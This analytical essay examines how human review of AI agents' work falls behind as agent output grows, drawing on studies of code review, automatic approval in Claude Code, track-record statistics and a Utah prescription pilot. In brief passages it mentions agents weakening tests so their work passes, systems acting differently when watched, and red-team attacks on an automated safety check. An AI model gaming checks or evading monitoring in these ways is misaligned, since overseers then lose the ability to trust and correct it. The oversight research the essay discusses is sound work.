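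The two main figures together suggest that many sessions stayed open for a long time. If the six agent hours per employee hour exclude waiting, and the agents worked for a fifth of their session time, there were 30 hours of open sessions for each hour an employee worked, or about seven sessions per employee open day and night. Few people watch 30 sessions at once during office hours, so overnight sessions are the more likely explanation. If the six hours include waiting, the agents worked only about 1.2 hours per employee hour, and the limit on supervision is much looser, at up to 50 minutes of employee time for each hour of agent work.

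Even waiting during office hours may not be a problem. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A company loses very little money when an agent waits, but it pays an engineer's salary even when the engineer is waiting. Someone who ran thirty of the half-hour agents from the formula would have each one working only a fifth of the time, and would get as much done as with seven perfectly timed ones. We should expect agents to spend a large share of their time waiting when people sensibly start more of them than they can attend to.

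#### Reading, managing and meeting

The amount the agents wrote is better evidence of a shortage. The authors estimated how long employees would need to read everything their interactive agents produced in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein reports their results as 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal, policy and trust, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. An engineer who spent a 40-hour week only reading would get through less than a tenth of the output.

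The estimate implies that engineers at Anthropic do not check their agents' work by reading all of it, while the legal staff could still read all of theirs in about two thirds of their week. Nobody needs to read everything, because much of what a coding agent writes along the way is of no use once the code works.

Employees also put more effort into managing agents, which the study calls "meta-work". This includes building tools to monitor agents, writing standing instructions and having one agent review another. Its share of employees' interactive sessions rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and Hochstein reports that it was highest among infrastructure staff, at 29%. These are shares of sessions with Claude, not of working time. It is unclear whether the growth in meta-work adds to supervision time overall, because an hour spent on a tool that sorts agents' requests may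 save many hours later.

Supervisors seem to badly need such a tool. One engineer in the study complained that the agents raised trivial requests with the same alarm as serious ones. Hochstein connects this to an old finding in automation research, that a machine can choose a good moment to interrupt people only if it has some model of what they are doing. If requests wait in line with no signal of urgency, an agent with a serious problem has to wait behind any trivial requests that came first.

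Calendar data showed the median Anthropic employee spending 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. For technical staff who manage nobody, the increase was 16%. One suggested explanation is that engineers now spend more of their time on strategy, which takes more conversation. Company growth may also have contributed, since Anthropic tripled in size in a year and people in larger companies usually have more colleagues to meet. Whatever the cause, more time in meetings leaves less time to supervise agents.

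Output still rose. Financial Express reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, code changes per engineer grew 5.1-fold and contracts per legal employee 3.1-fold. If engineers' hours stayed about the same, they spent roughly a fifth as much time on each change as before. The study also followed 192 engineers who adopted coding agents and 74 who had not yet done so, and output rose sharply among the adopters. However, people who choose to adopt AI may already be more productive, and more code does not mean better code.

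To check whether quality fell, the researchers compared code written by agents with code that the same employee wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase. They found no significant difference in how much of each was deleted or reversed within 90 days. This is reassuring about mistakes that cause visible trouble, but people delete faulty code only after they notice the fault. If engineers read less of what agents write, they will notice fewer faults, and the measure will make the code look better than it is.

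Anthropic has a commercial reason to show that its agents do a lot of work, and its staff know these tools better than almost anyone. According to the study, much of what the company does would not transfer to the rest of the economy. The study is good evidence that people at one unusual firm direct far more agent work than they can read, but weaker evidence that the firm would produce much more if they had more attention to give.

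#### How often long tasks need a person

The formula depends on how long agents run without help, which can be shorter than the tasks they are able to complete. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. If an agent on an eight-hour task needs one intervention halfway through, and each stop takes ten minutes, one person can supervise 25 such agents instead of 49.

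OpenAI's figure counts only tasks that succeeded, so it understates the attention that long tasks need. People also have to check the tasks that fail. If checking a job takes 80 minutes and one job in four turns out to be useless, each accepted job takes about 107 minutes of checking. On the other hand, some interventions may have been optional, such as a researcher changing direction after an early result. The share of tasks with an intervention is also a poor measure of human time, since a short reply and an afternoon of repairs both count as an intervention.

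### Tests and proofs instead of reading

The highest numbers of agents per person come from work that a machine can check. In July 2026 one engineer used about 50 agent workflows to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, to the programming language Rust. If all 50 ran at once, the formula implies that each hour of agent work took little more than a minute of the engineer's time, which is too little for anyone to read the code.

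Translating an existing program suits this way of working unusually well. Bun already had an extensive set of automated tests, which run the program and compare what it does with what it should do. The tests work whatever language the program is written in, so they could check the Rust version too. The people who wrote them over several years had done much of the checking in advance. Where the tests didn't settle what the Rust version should do, it could be compared with the old program.

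A new product has no older version to compare with, so somebody must decide what it should do and turn that decision into tests. *The Orchestration Tax is You* recommends that agents prove the routine part of their work by writing a passing test or producing a screenshot, so that people can save their attention for the rest. This catches careless errors, but an agent that misunderstood the request will probably write a test containing the same misunderstanding. An agent told only to make the tests pass can also weaken them or write code that handles only the cases they cover. A firm that wants to rely on tests should therefore keep them where the agent can't change them, and hide some of them from it.

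Even tests written in good faith cover only the cases someone thought of. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer trying a billion of them every second would need almost 585 years to finish. Tests also tend to miss slow performance under heavy use, security holes and code too tangled to change later, and they do not show whether the product was worth building. The OpenAI team described earlier still needed people to try its product.

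A formal proof does cover every case. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematical proofs, and a small part of it, called the kernel, checks that each step follows from the ones before. The same method can prove that a program has a particular property for all inputs. The reader can skip the proof, which may run to thousands of lines, and read only the statement at the top and the definitions it depends on. The time this takes depends on how complicated the claim is and hardly at all on how long the agent worked, so $c$ in the formula is close to zero.

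A person must still check that the statement being proved is the right one, which can be hard. For example, someone might ask an agent for a program that sorts a list and a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this request, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The statement must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. Definitions can also surprise a reader. Lean's main library of mathematics defines any number divided by zero as zero, so a formula may hold in Lean where a mathematician would call it meaningless. A proof can also rest on an extra assumption that its author added, although Lean can list the assumptions a proof uses. Proofs about software describe a model of the computer and its users, and the real ones may behave differently.

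Machine checks reduce reading only where people can state exactly what they want, and people in many occupations can't. A slide shown at the 2026 World's Fair of AI Engineer, a conference for software developers, contrasts software, where work passes if the tests succeed and another agent may do the review, with company accounts, where American law requires a financial controller to sign off. Lawyers also have to read contracts themselves, because no test can establish that a contract protects a client against a dispute that nobody has foreseen. At Anthropic, the legal staff could still read everything their agents produced in 26 hours a week, but that was only about a sixteenth as much text as the engineers' agents produced. If the legal agents' output doubled, reading it would take 52 hours a week.

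## What firms do when AI output outruns human reviewers

Once AI produces more work than a firm's reviewers can read, as it already does among Anthropic's engineers, the firm has to change how it reviews. Its options follow from a simple identity:

$$\text{decisions completed} = \frac{\text{reviewer hours}}{\text{human-reviewed share} \times \text{hours per review}}$$

Suppose a firm has ten reviewers who each spend 20 hours a week on reviews, and every decision gets a half-hour review. The firm can complete 400 decisions a week. To reach 800, it can hire ten more reviewers, cut the average review to 15 minutes, or let half of the decisions take effect without review. It can also combine smaller changes, whose effects multiply. With 25% more reviewer hours, 20% shorter reviews and 20% of decisions left unreviewed, it would complete about 780 decisions a week.

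The identity includes both correct and incorrect decisions. Hiring good reviewers should keep quality about the same. Reviewing faster or reviewing less will probably lower it, unless the old reviews took longer than necessary.

### A company that told its engineers to double their output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one company through this choice. The unnamed company sells software to other businesses and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged, and gave them twelve months to do it. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the main code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

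Output might have risen without AI, so the researchers took advantage of developers starting to use AI tools in different months. They compared the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. If a new user's output rose by 30% while those colleagues' output rose by 10%, the estimated effect of AI would be roughly 20 percentage points. This staggered difference-in-differences design works only if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Developers' output was flat in the months before they started, which supports that assumption. However, developers chose when to start, and about a third of the 113 people counted as never using AI had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written.

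The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably explains only part of this increase. The researchers' preferred estimate is that a developer's output rose by about 12% on starting to use AI and kept rising with use, to about 1.5 times its earlier level. Two stricter methods put the average effect at only 14% to 18%, and neither result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

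The company as a whole submitted 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

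He and colleagues do not put these figures into the identity, but doing so shows that having 1.5 times as many reviewers, and reviewing 68% of pull requests instead of 89%, would let the company handle about twice as many pull requests as before. To handle 3.1 times as many, reviewers also had to review about 1.6 times as many pull requests each, by spending less time on each one or more time on reviewing overall. If their reviewing hours stayed the same, the average review became about 37% shorter while the typical change became much longer.

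The number of written comments suggests that developers whose tools write the code mostly did not spend their spare hours reviewing. The number of pull requests with a human comment rose by a factor of about 1.7 (3.1 × 21/39), but the number per reviewer rose by a factor of only about 1.1.

This calculation is reliable only if all the starting figures describe the same months. Growth in volume and reviewers is measured from early 2025, but the 39% has no clear date, and the share of merged pull requests with a comment had peaked at about 48% before the mandate. Starting from 48% gives 0.9 instead of 1.1. A direct count avoids this problem and gives a similar result. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled.

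Careful attention, measured by written comments, behaved like a fixed factor. It didn't cap the company's output because the company let automated reviews and silent approvals (those without a written comment) replace it.

For a while, work waited for reviewers. Among pull requests that received a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first draft to completion before the surge and at least 114 hours at the peak. In 2026 the figure was still about 73 hours. The wait across all pull requests fell much further, because more of them avoided the slow queue. Late in the period, the company also began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Its managers may have decided that AI review was good enough, and so might have cut human review even with plenty of reviewers. The study cannot rule this out, but the queue grew first, which suggests that a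 shortage of reviewers at least contributed.

The available measures of quality barely changed. The revert rate, which is the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly. After merging an AI-written pull request, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the same code repository within a week, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general, without repairs taking up a larger share of their work.

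These measures are crude, as He and colleagues acknowledge. They miss service failures and code that will be hard to maintain, and the company may have applied its AI label mainly to safer changes. A steady revert rate on three times the volume would also mean three times as many reverts. Still, a sudden collapse in quality would probably have shown up, and none did.

Unlimited tool budgets and many new code repositories made the company an unusually favourable place to test AI, so the researchers treat its gains as an upper bound on what a typical firm would get. Its willingness to cut human review may be just as unusual, since a bank or hospital with the same backlog might have let the work wait.

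### Fewer comments in open-source projects

Public software projects had no such mandate. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied 2,135 code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. They counted only reviews and merges in the first eight weeks after submission, so that recent pull requests would not look neglected just because they were new. They identified AI use by the traces that tools leave, such as a signature line, and found them in about 17% of pull requests by the end of the study period. This figure is a minimum because many tools leave no trace.

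The median regular contributor submitted almost three times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024. People reviewed about 80% of merged pull requests that had no trace of AI, roughly the same share as before. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with a trace of AI, but this gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of contributors instead of their number of pull requests.

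Comments fell much more. In early 2024, reviewers left about 4 comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026 they left 1.8 on code without a trace of AI and 1.4 on code with one. Much of this drop reflects longer pull requests. The monthly figures imply that the average reviewed pull request without a trace of AI grew from about 370 lines to about 600, while the comments on it fell from about 1.4 to 1.1. That is a drop of about a quarter per pull request, compared with more than half per line. The line counts also include files that software generates automatically, which few reviewers would read. Reviewers did comment less, but the per-line figure probably overstates the decline.

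Human review fell sharply for 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. These accounts produced about 5% of merged pull requests in early 2024 and 15% in the spring of 2026. People reviewed about half of their work at the start and 20% in June 2026. In projects that were active throughout, however, people reviewed 44% of it in June 2026, so most of the fall came from the changing mix of projects. The researchers identified these accounts by volume alone, so some may use ordinary automation instead of AI.

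Judging by the study's counts, projects also appear to have accepted a smaller share of the code people submitted. Merged pull requests equalled about 75% of those submitted in early 2024 and 57% in the second quarter of 2026. The number of people submitting code roughly quadrupled over the same period, and many newcomers probably sent poor work, so a shortage of reviewers may not be the cause. Still, volunteers who run a public project can ignore a stranger's contribution more easily than a company can ignore its employees' work. At the company with the mandate, the merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%.

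Other evidence suggests that human review of agents' work in public projects has instead increased. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that in mid-2025 more than half of the merged pull requests written by agents had received no human review. By early 2026 the figure had fallen to about 14%, the same as for pull requests written by people. Developers seem to have become more careful with agents' work as they got used to it. Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with a study by Yu and colleagues, in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

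Part of the disagreement is about who counts as a reviewer. In 40% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the work was the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5% of human-written ones. Agents' work receives more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. Counting the developer as the author seems better, because someone who asked for a change and wants it finished is not well placed to reject it.

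### Who really decides

The difference between approving a change and deciding on it is the one that Aghion and Tirole drew between formal and real authority. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. The superior succeeds with probability $E$ and the subordinate with probability $e$. Some of the projects would be disastrous, so a person who has learned nothing would do nothing rather than pick one at random. A superior who has the information chooses the project she prefers. If only the subordinate has it, she accepts the subordinate's proposal, because she expects it to be better than doing nothing. The subordinate therefore makes the real decision with probability

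$$(1 - E)\,e,$$

although the superior never gives up the right to overrule.

If the superior learns enough to judge 40% of cases and the subordinate 90%, the subordinate in effect decides the 54% that only the subordinate can judge. If overload then halves the superior's share to 20%, the subordinate decides 72%, even though nobody has changed the rules or handed over any power.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, formal authority also moved away from reviewers, as the share of pull requests that no person reviewed grew from 11% to 32%. Reviewers kept the formal right to decide on the half of pull requests they approved silently, but they may not have known enough to use it. A silent approval may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, and silent approvals made up about the same share of pull requests before the mandate. But each reviewer now gave about twice as many,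 and on longer changes. Unless reviewers spent much more time on this work, they knew less about each change they approved.

Aghion and Tirole saw an advantage in this loss of control, because subordinates work harder to find good projects when they expect their choices to stand. An AI agent does not need this encouragement, and the developers who use agents may put in less effort instead. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 others. Of those who compared their experience with the time before AI coding tools, 49% said they now more often met code authors who could not explain their own changes, and 26% said less often.

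A developer can now submit an agent-written change without understanding it, which breaks the model's assumption that a subordinate who has learned nothing proposes nothing. If the reviewer then approves the change without reading it closely, neither of them knows whether it is right, and the agent's choice stands.

Reviewers may still have authority over the most important decisions. In the same survey, 71% said their reviews had shifted toward larger questions such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. A reviewer can check that a change solves the right problem without reading each line, but risks missing faults that only a close reading would reveal.

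### Tired reviewers and too much trust in automated advice

Reviewing for more hours helps less than the identity suggests, because a tired reviewer gets less done in the last hour than in the first. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 56% of respondents said that review drained them more than it had before AI-assisted coding, while 24% disagreed. 53% said they had less patience and focus for review, and 47% said they now more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, while 19% said they did so less often. One interviewee said that code authors "want an approval, they don't want a review".

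The survey relies on self-reports from a single company, and many respondents compared the present with the past from memory. Only 9% of recipients responded, and people who dislike reviewing may have been more likely to do so. The survey is therefore good evidence that many reviewers feel overloaded, but it can't show how many more faults they miss as a result.

Tired reviewers are tempted to accept whatever a machine recommends. Among respondents who used AI in their reviews, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review had been insufficient after relying on it. Developers suggested remedies for the other most severe problems with AI review, such as inaccurate or long-winded comments, but none for over-reliance. Over-reliance is hard for reviewers to correct themselves, since those who trust the tool too much have little reason to notice.

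Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that current ways of building and deploying agents do not support effective human oversight and contribute to its decline. Randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin suggest one way this could happen. According to Bodkin and colleagues, developers in these experiments who used AI while learning a new programming library became worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding errors, and were not significantly faster on average. If reviewers lose these skills, each review will take longer or catch less, and the firm's review capacity will shrink even if the number of reviewers stays the same.

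The experiments tested people who were learning something new, so experienced reviewers may fare better. In an experiment published in 1996, Mosier and colleagues found that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automated advice. A firm that asks for more approvals each week without asking reviewers to justify any of them gives them an incentive to check less.

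Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield propose restoring accountability through random audits. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work at an AI company and question the people responsible, who would have to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, the company would have to pause any release that depended on that work until they could. A small number of audits is enough to detect widespread ignorance. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one, because the chance that all 17 pass is $0.75^{17}$, or less than 1%. If only 5% would fail, the same 99% chance requires 90 audits.

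A trial of about 22 audits would take auditors roughly 1,000 hours. At about 45 hours each, audits could reveal that people no longer understand their work, but they would miss most individual mistakes. No company has tried them yet.

### AI systems that review AI's work

The largest change at the company with the mandate was in automated review, which grew from about 19% of pull requests to about 84%. A firm can add AI reviewers as easily as it can add the agents whose work they check, so it is unlikely to run short of them. They are less certain to reduce the load on human reviewers.

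At the company that Newman and colleagues surveyed, 82% of respondents had used AI for reviews. Most said it had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%). Yet users reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of reviews than non-users. The researchers suggest this is because people with too much to review are the most likely to turn to AI. That is plausible, but the survey still shows no sign that AI review solves the problem.

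One reason may be that AI reviewers give people more to read. Of the respondents who had seen AI-generated comments, 89% had checked whether the comments were valid or relevant. More than half of those who answered a question about length found the comments too long or complex at least half the time. An AI review saves human time if it replaces or shortens a human review, but it may take more time than it saves if people read the original change and the AI's comments, then check whether the comments are right.

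When firms replace human reviewers with AI, the AI reviewers may have the same blind spots as the AI that wrote the work. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes and catches 70 itself, leaving 30. If each AI reviewer independently catches 70% of the mistakes it sees, a few reviewers will remove nearly all of them. But if 20 of the 30 come from a misunderstanding that every AI reviewer shares, those 20 will remain no matter how many AI reviewers the firm adds.

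| AI reviewers | Mistakes left if reviewers err independently | Mistakes left if they share 20 blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 9 | 23 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 20.9 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 20.3 |

The numbers are invented, and the real overlap between authors and reviewers could be much smaller. The survey offers some indirect evidence. Developers rated running several AI reviews, or several AI reviewers, on the same change as very helpful, which suggests that a second pass often finds something new. But some interviewees said the extra reviewers sometimes found the same problems, and 54% of respondents said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time.

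AI tools that write code and those that review it probably share some mistakes because both lack background knowledge. Interviewees said that both often missed things a team knows but has never written down, especially in old code. One described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have disrupted the way people view their email. The team noticed only after merging the change into the main code. An AI reviewer without that knowledge could easily have made the same mistake.

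Many teams are writing down knowledge that had gone unrecorded and giving it to their AI tools. This helps both the author and the reviewer, but errors in what the teams write down mislead both. Using a different model for the review, or having it look only for particular problems such as security holes, may reduce the mistakes that author and reviewer share, but neither approach can supply facts that nobody has recorded.

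Human reviewers also share blind spots, especially when they sit on the same team as the author and learned the code from the same colleagues. AI review should be compared with human review as it actually happens, and an AI that reads every line may well catch more than a tired person who approves a change without comment at the end of a long day. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield argue that AI review should not replace human understanding until someone has proved that it is adequate. That standard makes sense for the development of powerful AI systems, which is their subject, but it would be far stricter than anything firms ever required of human review if they applied it to every small change in ordinary business software.

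Reviewers also learn from reviewing code, and they miss that when an AI does it for them. In the survey, 62% said their reviews now felt less like a chance to mentor the author, and 19% disagreed. Respondents were almost evenly split on whether review had become less useful for keeping up their own understanding of the code. One interviewee, who had built a review agent, was reluctant to let it run by itself because reviewing was his main way of knowing what was happening in the product.

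Some firms keep people for the difficult cases instead. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer at the consulting company Cognizant, said the company had begun by requiring human approval for every transaction its agents started. As it comes to trust the agents, it is letting them decide more on their own, and one agent may watch another and call in a person when a transaction looks unusual. This could greatly reduce the share of transactions that people review while keeping people on the cases most likely to go wrong. But agents can miss mistakes, so people also have to check some of the transactions that no agent flagged, ideally chosen at random.

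## How long it takes to earn trust through a track record

A firm that drops human review as it comes to trust its AI agents, as Cognizant is doing, has to decide how many good decisions the agents must make first. A few dozen are enough where mistakes are minor, but the firm may need tens of thousands where they are serious. People have to check all of these decisions before review can end, so building trust uses up reviewer time that the firm hopes to save.

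### The rule of three

Suppose a system gets a share $p$ of its decisions wrong. The chance that $n$ decisions in a row contain no failure is $(1-p)^n$. A clean record rules out any failure rate that would have made such a record very unlikely, which by convention means less than 5% likely. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives, to a close approximation,

$$p = \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a system makes $n$ decisions without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean decisions, a firm can be 95% confident that the system fails less than 1% of the time. Showing at the same confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 decisions takes about 30,000 clean ones. If a person spends five minutes checking each, that is 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time work.

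A system that only just meets the standard has a 5% chance of passing this test, which requires 30,000 decisions without a mistake. Even a system ten times better than the standard has only a 74% chance. If the system makes one mistake, the firm needs about 47,000 decisions in total to support the same claim, and if it makes two, the firm needs about 63,000.

The acceptable failure rate depends on what a failure costs. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, a five-minute check costs $5 and is worth doing only if skipping it would lose more than $5 on average.

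| Cost of one failure | Failure rate at which checking stops paying | Clean decisions needed | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 2.5 hours |
| $5,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| $50,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 hours |
| $5 million | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 250,000 hours |

In every row, checking costs three times as much in total as a single failure. Quicker checks don't reduce this total, because a cheaper check is still worth doing at a lower failure rate, so the firm needs a longer record before it can stop checking.

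The total also doesn't depend on how many decisions the firm goes on to make. A firm that makes a million decisions a year would need 83,000 hours a year to check them all, so spending 2,500 hours once is well worth it. A firm that makes 3,000 a year would need a decade to build a record of 30,000. Small firms therefore have a strong reason to rely on records that a supplier, an insurer or a regulator has collected from many users.

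The rule assumes that the reviewer notices every failure, and this assumption can be badly wrong. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a coding agent asked each of 1,053 paid testers to approve one clearly dangerous command among routine ones. Only 13.6% refused the dangerous command. If reviewers caught failures at that rate, 30,000 decisions without a detected failure would show only that the system fails less than about once in 1,400 decisions. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people probably take more care when their own work is at risk.

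Relying on a track record also means assuming that the unchecked decisions will resemble the checked ones. That assumption can fail if a new kind of customer appears, or if the system behaves differently when it can tell it is being watched.

### The record of driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, estimates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. It starts from the American rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet. If a safety driver had to watch the whole 275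 million miles, that would take 11 million hours of human attention at the same speed.

Self-driving cars have since covered much of that distance, mostly with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo, which has the longest record, reported 127 million such miles by September 2025. At the American death rate, about 1.4 deaths would be expected over those miles, so even with no deaths, Waymo could show only that its rate was below about 2.4 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate.

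Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a shorter record provides more evidence about them. Kusano and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for Waymo, compared the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. The exact percentage is uncertain because there were very few such crashes, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

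California allowed commercial driverless rides without waiting for proof about deaths. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial use, while the state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. In August 2023 the commission let Waymo and its rival Cruise charge for driverless rides at any hour throughout San Francisco. By the end of that October, Waymo's cars had driven about 7 million miles without a driver, less than 3% of the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. The state relied on evidence about less serious accidents and kept the power to withdraw its permission.

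In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Within weeks, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented safety information. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the taxi service the following year. Waymo kept its permits and expanded to Los Angeles.

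Self-driving car companies had a great advantage over firms that use AI for office work because crashes are usually obvious. Once the safety driver has left, the fleet adds to its record without anyone checking each mile, whereas a wrong clause in a contract may go unnoticed until the contract ends up in court.

### What firms can hurry and what they can't

If 1,000 copies of an AI system each make 30 decisions a day, they make 30,000 decisions in one day. The firm can split the checking among as many reviewers as it can afford. If checking those decisions takes 2,500 hours, 300 reviewers can finish in a little over one working day.

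Firms can also create rare events instead of waiting for them. If one command in 10,000 were dangerous, Anthropic would have had to watch more than 10 million ordinary commands to collect the 1,053 dangerous ones in its experiment. It planted them instead and tested an automated check on them, and the check blocked 89%. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, then attacked the check with invented cases, and Anthropic used the results to cut the share of attacks that got through from 12% to 7%. Planted cases cover only the dangers somebody thought of, and Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

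Outcomes are much harder to speed up. A lender that approves 30,000 loans in a day has to wait a year or more to learn which borrowers default, and a drug's side effects may take months to appear. Waiting takes almost no staff time, so hiring more reviewers doesn't shorten the delay. Early signs such as a missed first payment help, but they are weaker evidence than the outcome itself.

A lender can run old applications through the new system and compare its decisions with how the loans turned out. That takes an afternoon, but the lender knows the outcome only for loans it granted. If the system would have approved an applicant the lender rejected, the lender can't check whether the system was right.

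Thirty thousand decisions made in one day are also weaker evidence than the same number spread over several years. All the loans would face the same economic conditions, and all the copies would make the same mistakes. If the decisions fall into 300 kinds of case and the system always gets a given kind either right or wrong, the firm has in effect made only 300 observations. The rule of three then gives an upper bound on the error rate of 1% instead of 0.01%.

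### Claude Code users and automatic approval

Most firms don't calculate any of this. Their staff watch a system less after using it for a while. Yu and Talwalkar (2025) interviewed 16 people in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector for *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* People in all four fields described their views of AI improving with exposure, especially where their organisation had also adopted it.

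Anthropic has measured something similar on a much larger scale, using logs from Claude Code. At the time, the agent asked users to approve each action by default, but they could let it proceed without asking. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in this early-2026 analysis, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over the same range, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from about 5% to about 9% (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent).

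Anthropic offers a sensible explanation for why experienced users who let the agent run freely also interrupt it more often. Users who approve every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, so they rarely need to interrupt. Once they give up those approvals, they have to watch the work and step in. On this reading, experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way.

The rise in automatic approval with experience could come from selection rather than growing trust. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 new users, 200 always approve automatically and 800 never do. If 150 of the first group and 200 of the second are still using the tool after 750 sessions, the share who approve automatically has risen from 20% to 43%, although nobody has changed their mind. This is a serious possibility because the sample consisted of people who had joined after 19 September 2025. Anyone who had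 reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day, weekends included, and probably liked the tool from the start.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) mentions another explanation, that users may be configuring the product to match their preference for independence as they learn what it can do. Weariness with approval prompts could also contribute. Following the same people over time would separate those who changed from those who left. Even then, the figures would measure how much people trusted the agent, not whether it had earned that trust. A user who had seen 750 sessions go well could conclude only that fewer than about one in 250 goes badly.

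The agent's longest stretches of unattended work also grew. The Decoder reports that turns at the 99.9th percentile went from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, although the median stayed at about 45 seconds. Anthropic concludes that users give models less freedom than the models can handle, citing an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The estimate measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent runs, as Anthropic acknowledges, so comparing it with turn length doesn't show how large the gap is. Anthropic also sells agents, so it benefits when people believe they could safely hand over more work.

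Data from August 2026 onward will be much weaker evidence of trust. That month, Anthropic made an automated check, instead of the user's approval, the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans, and most users will now leave actions unapproved because that is the default. Anthropic justified the change with tests such as the experiment on dangerous commands, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

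### Utah's staged handover of prescription renewals

Utah's contract with the health company Doctronic provides for a shift from checking an AI system's work to trusting it. The system renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. The state agreed not to enforce, for twelve months, the laws that would otherwise prohibit this. The system covers 191 drugs, none of them controlled substances, and it can't start a treatment or change a dose.

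The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

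Accounts differ on the schedule for checking the AI's decisions in Doctronic's Utah prescription refill pilot. Medical Economics (2026) reported that doctors would check the first 250 decisions in each class of drug, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a check of a 10% sample.

If each patient makes one request and each check takes five minutes, the first two phases need only about 104 hours of doctors' time. That is enough to find common mistakes, since one that occurs in 1% of cases has a 92% chance of appearing in the first 250. But a serious harm that occurs once in 10,000 renewals has only a 12% chance of appearing in all 1,250, even if doctors could recognise it on the day of the check, so the schedule can't establish that such harms are rare.

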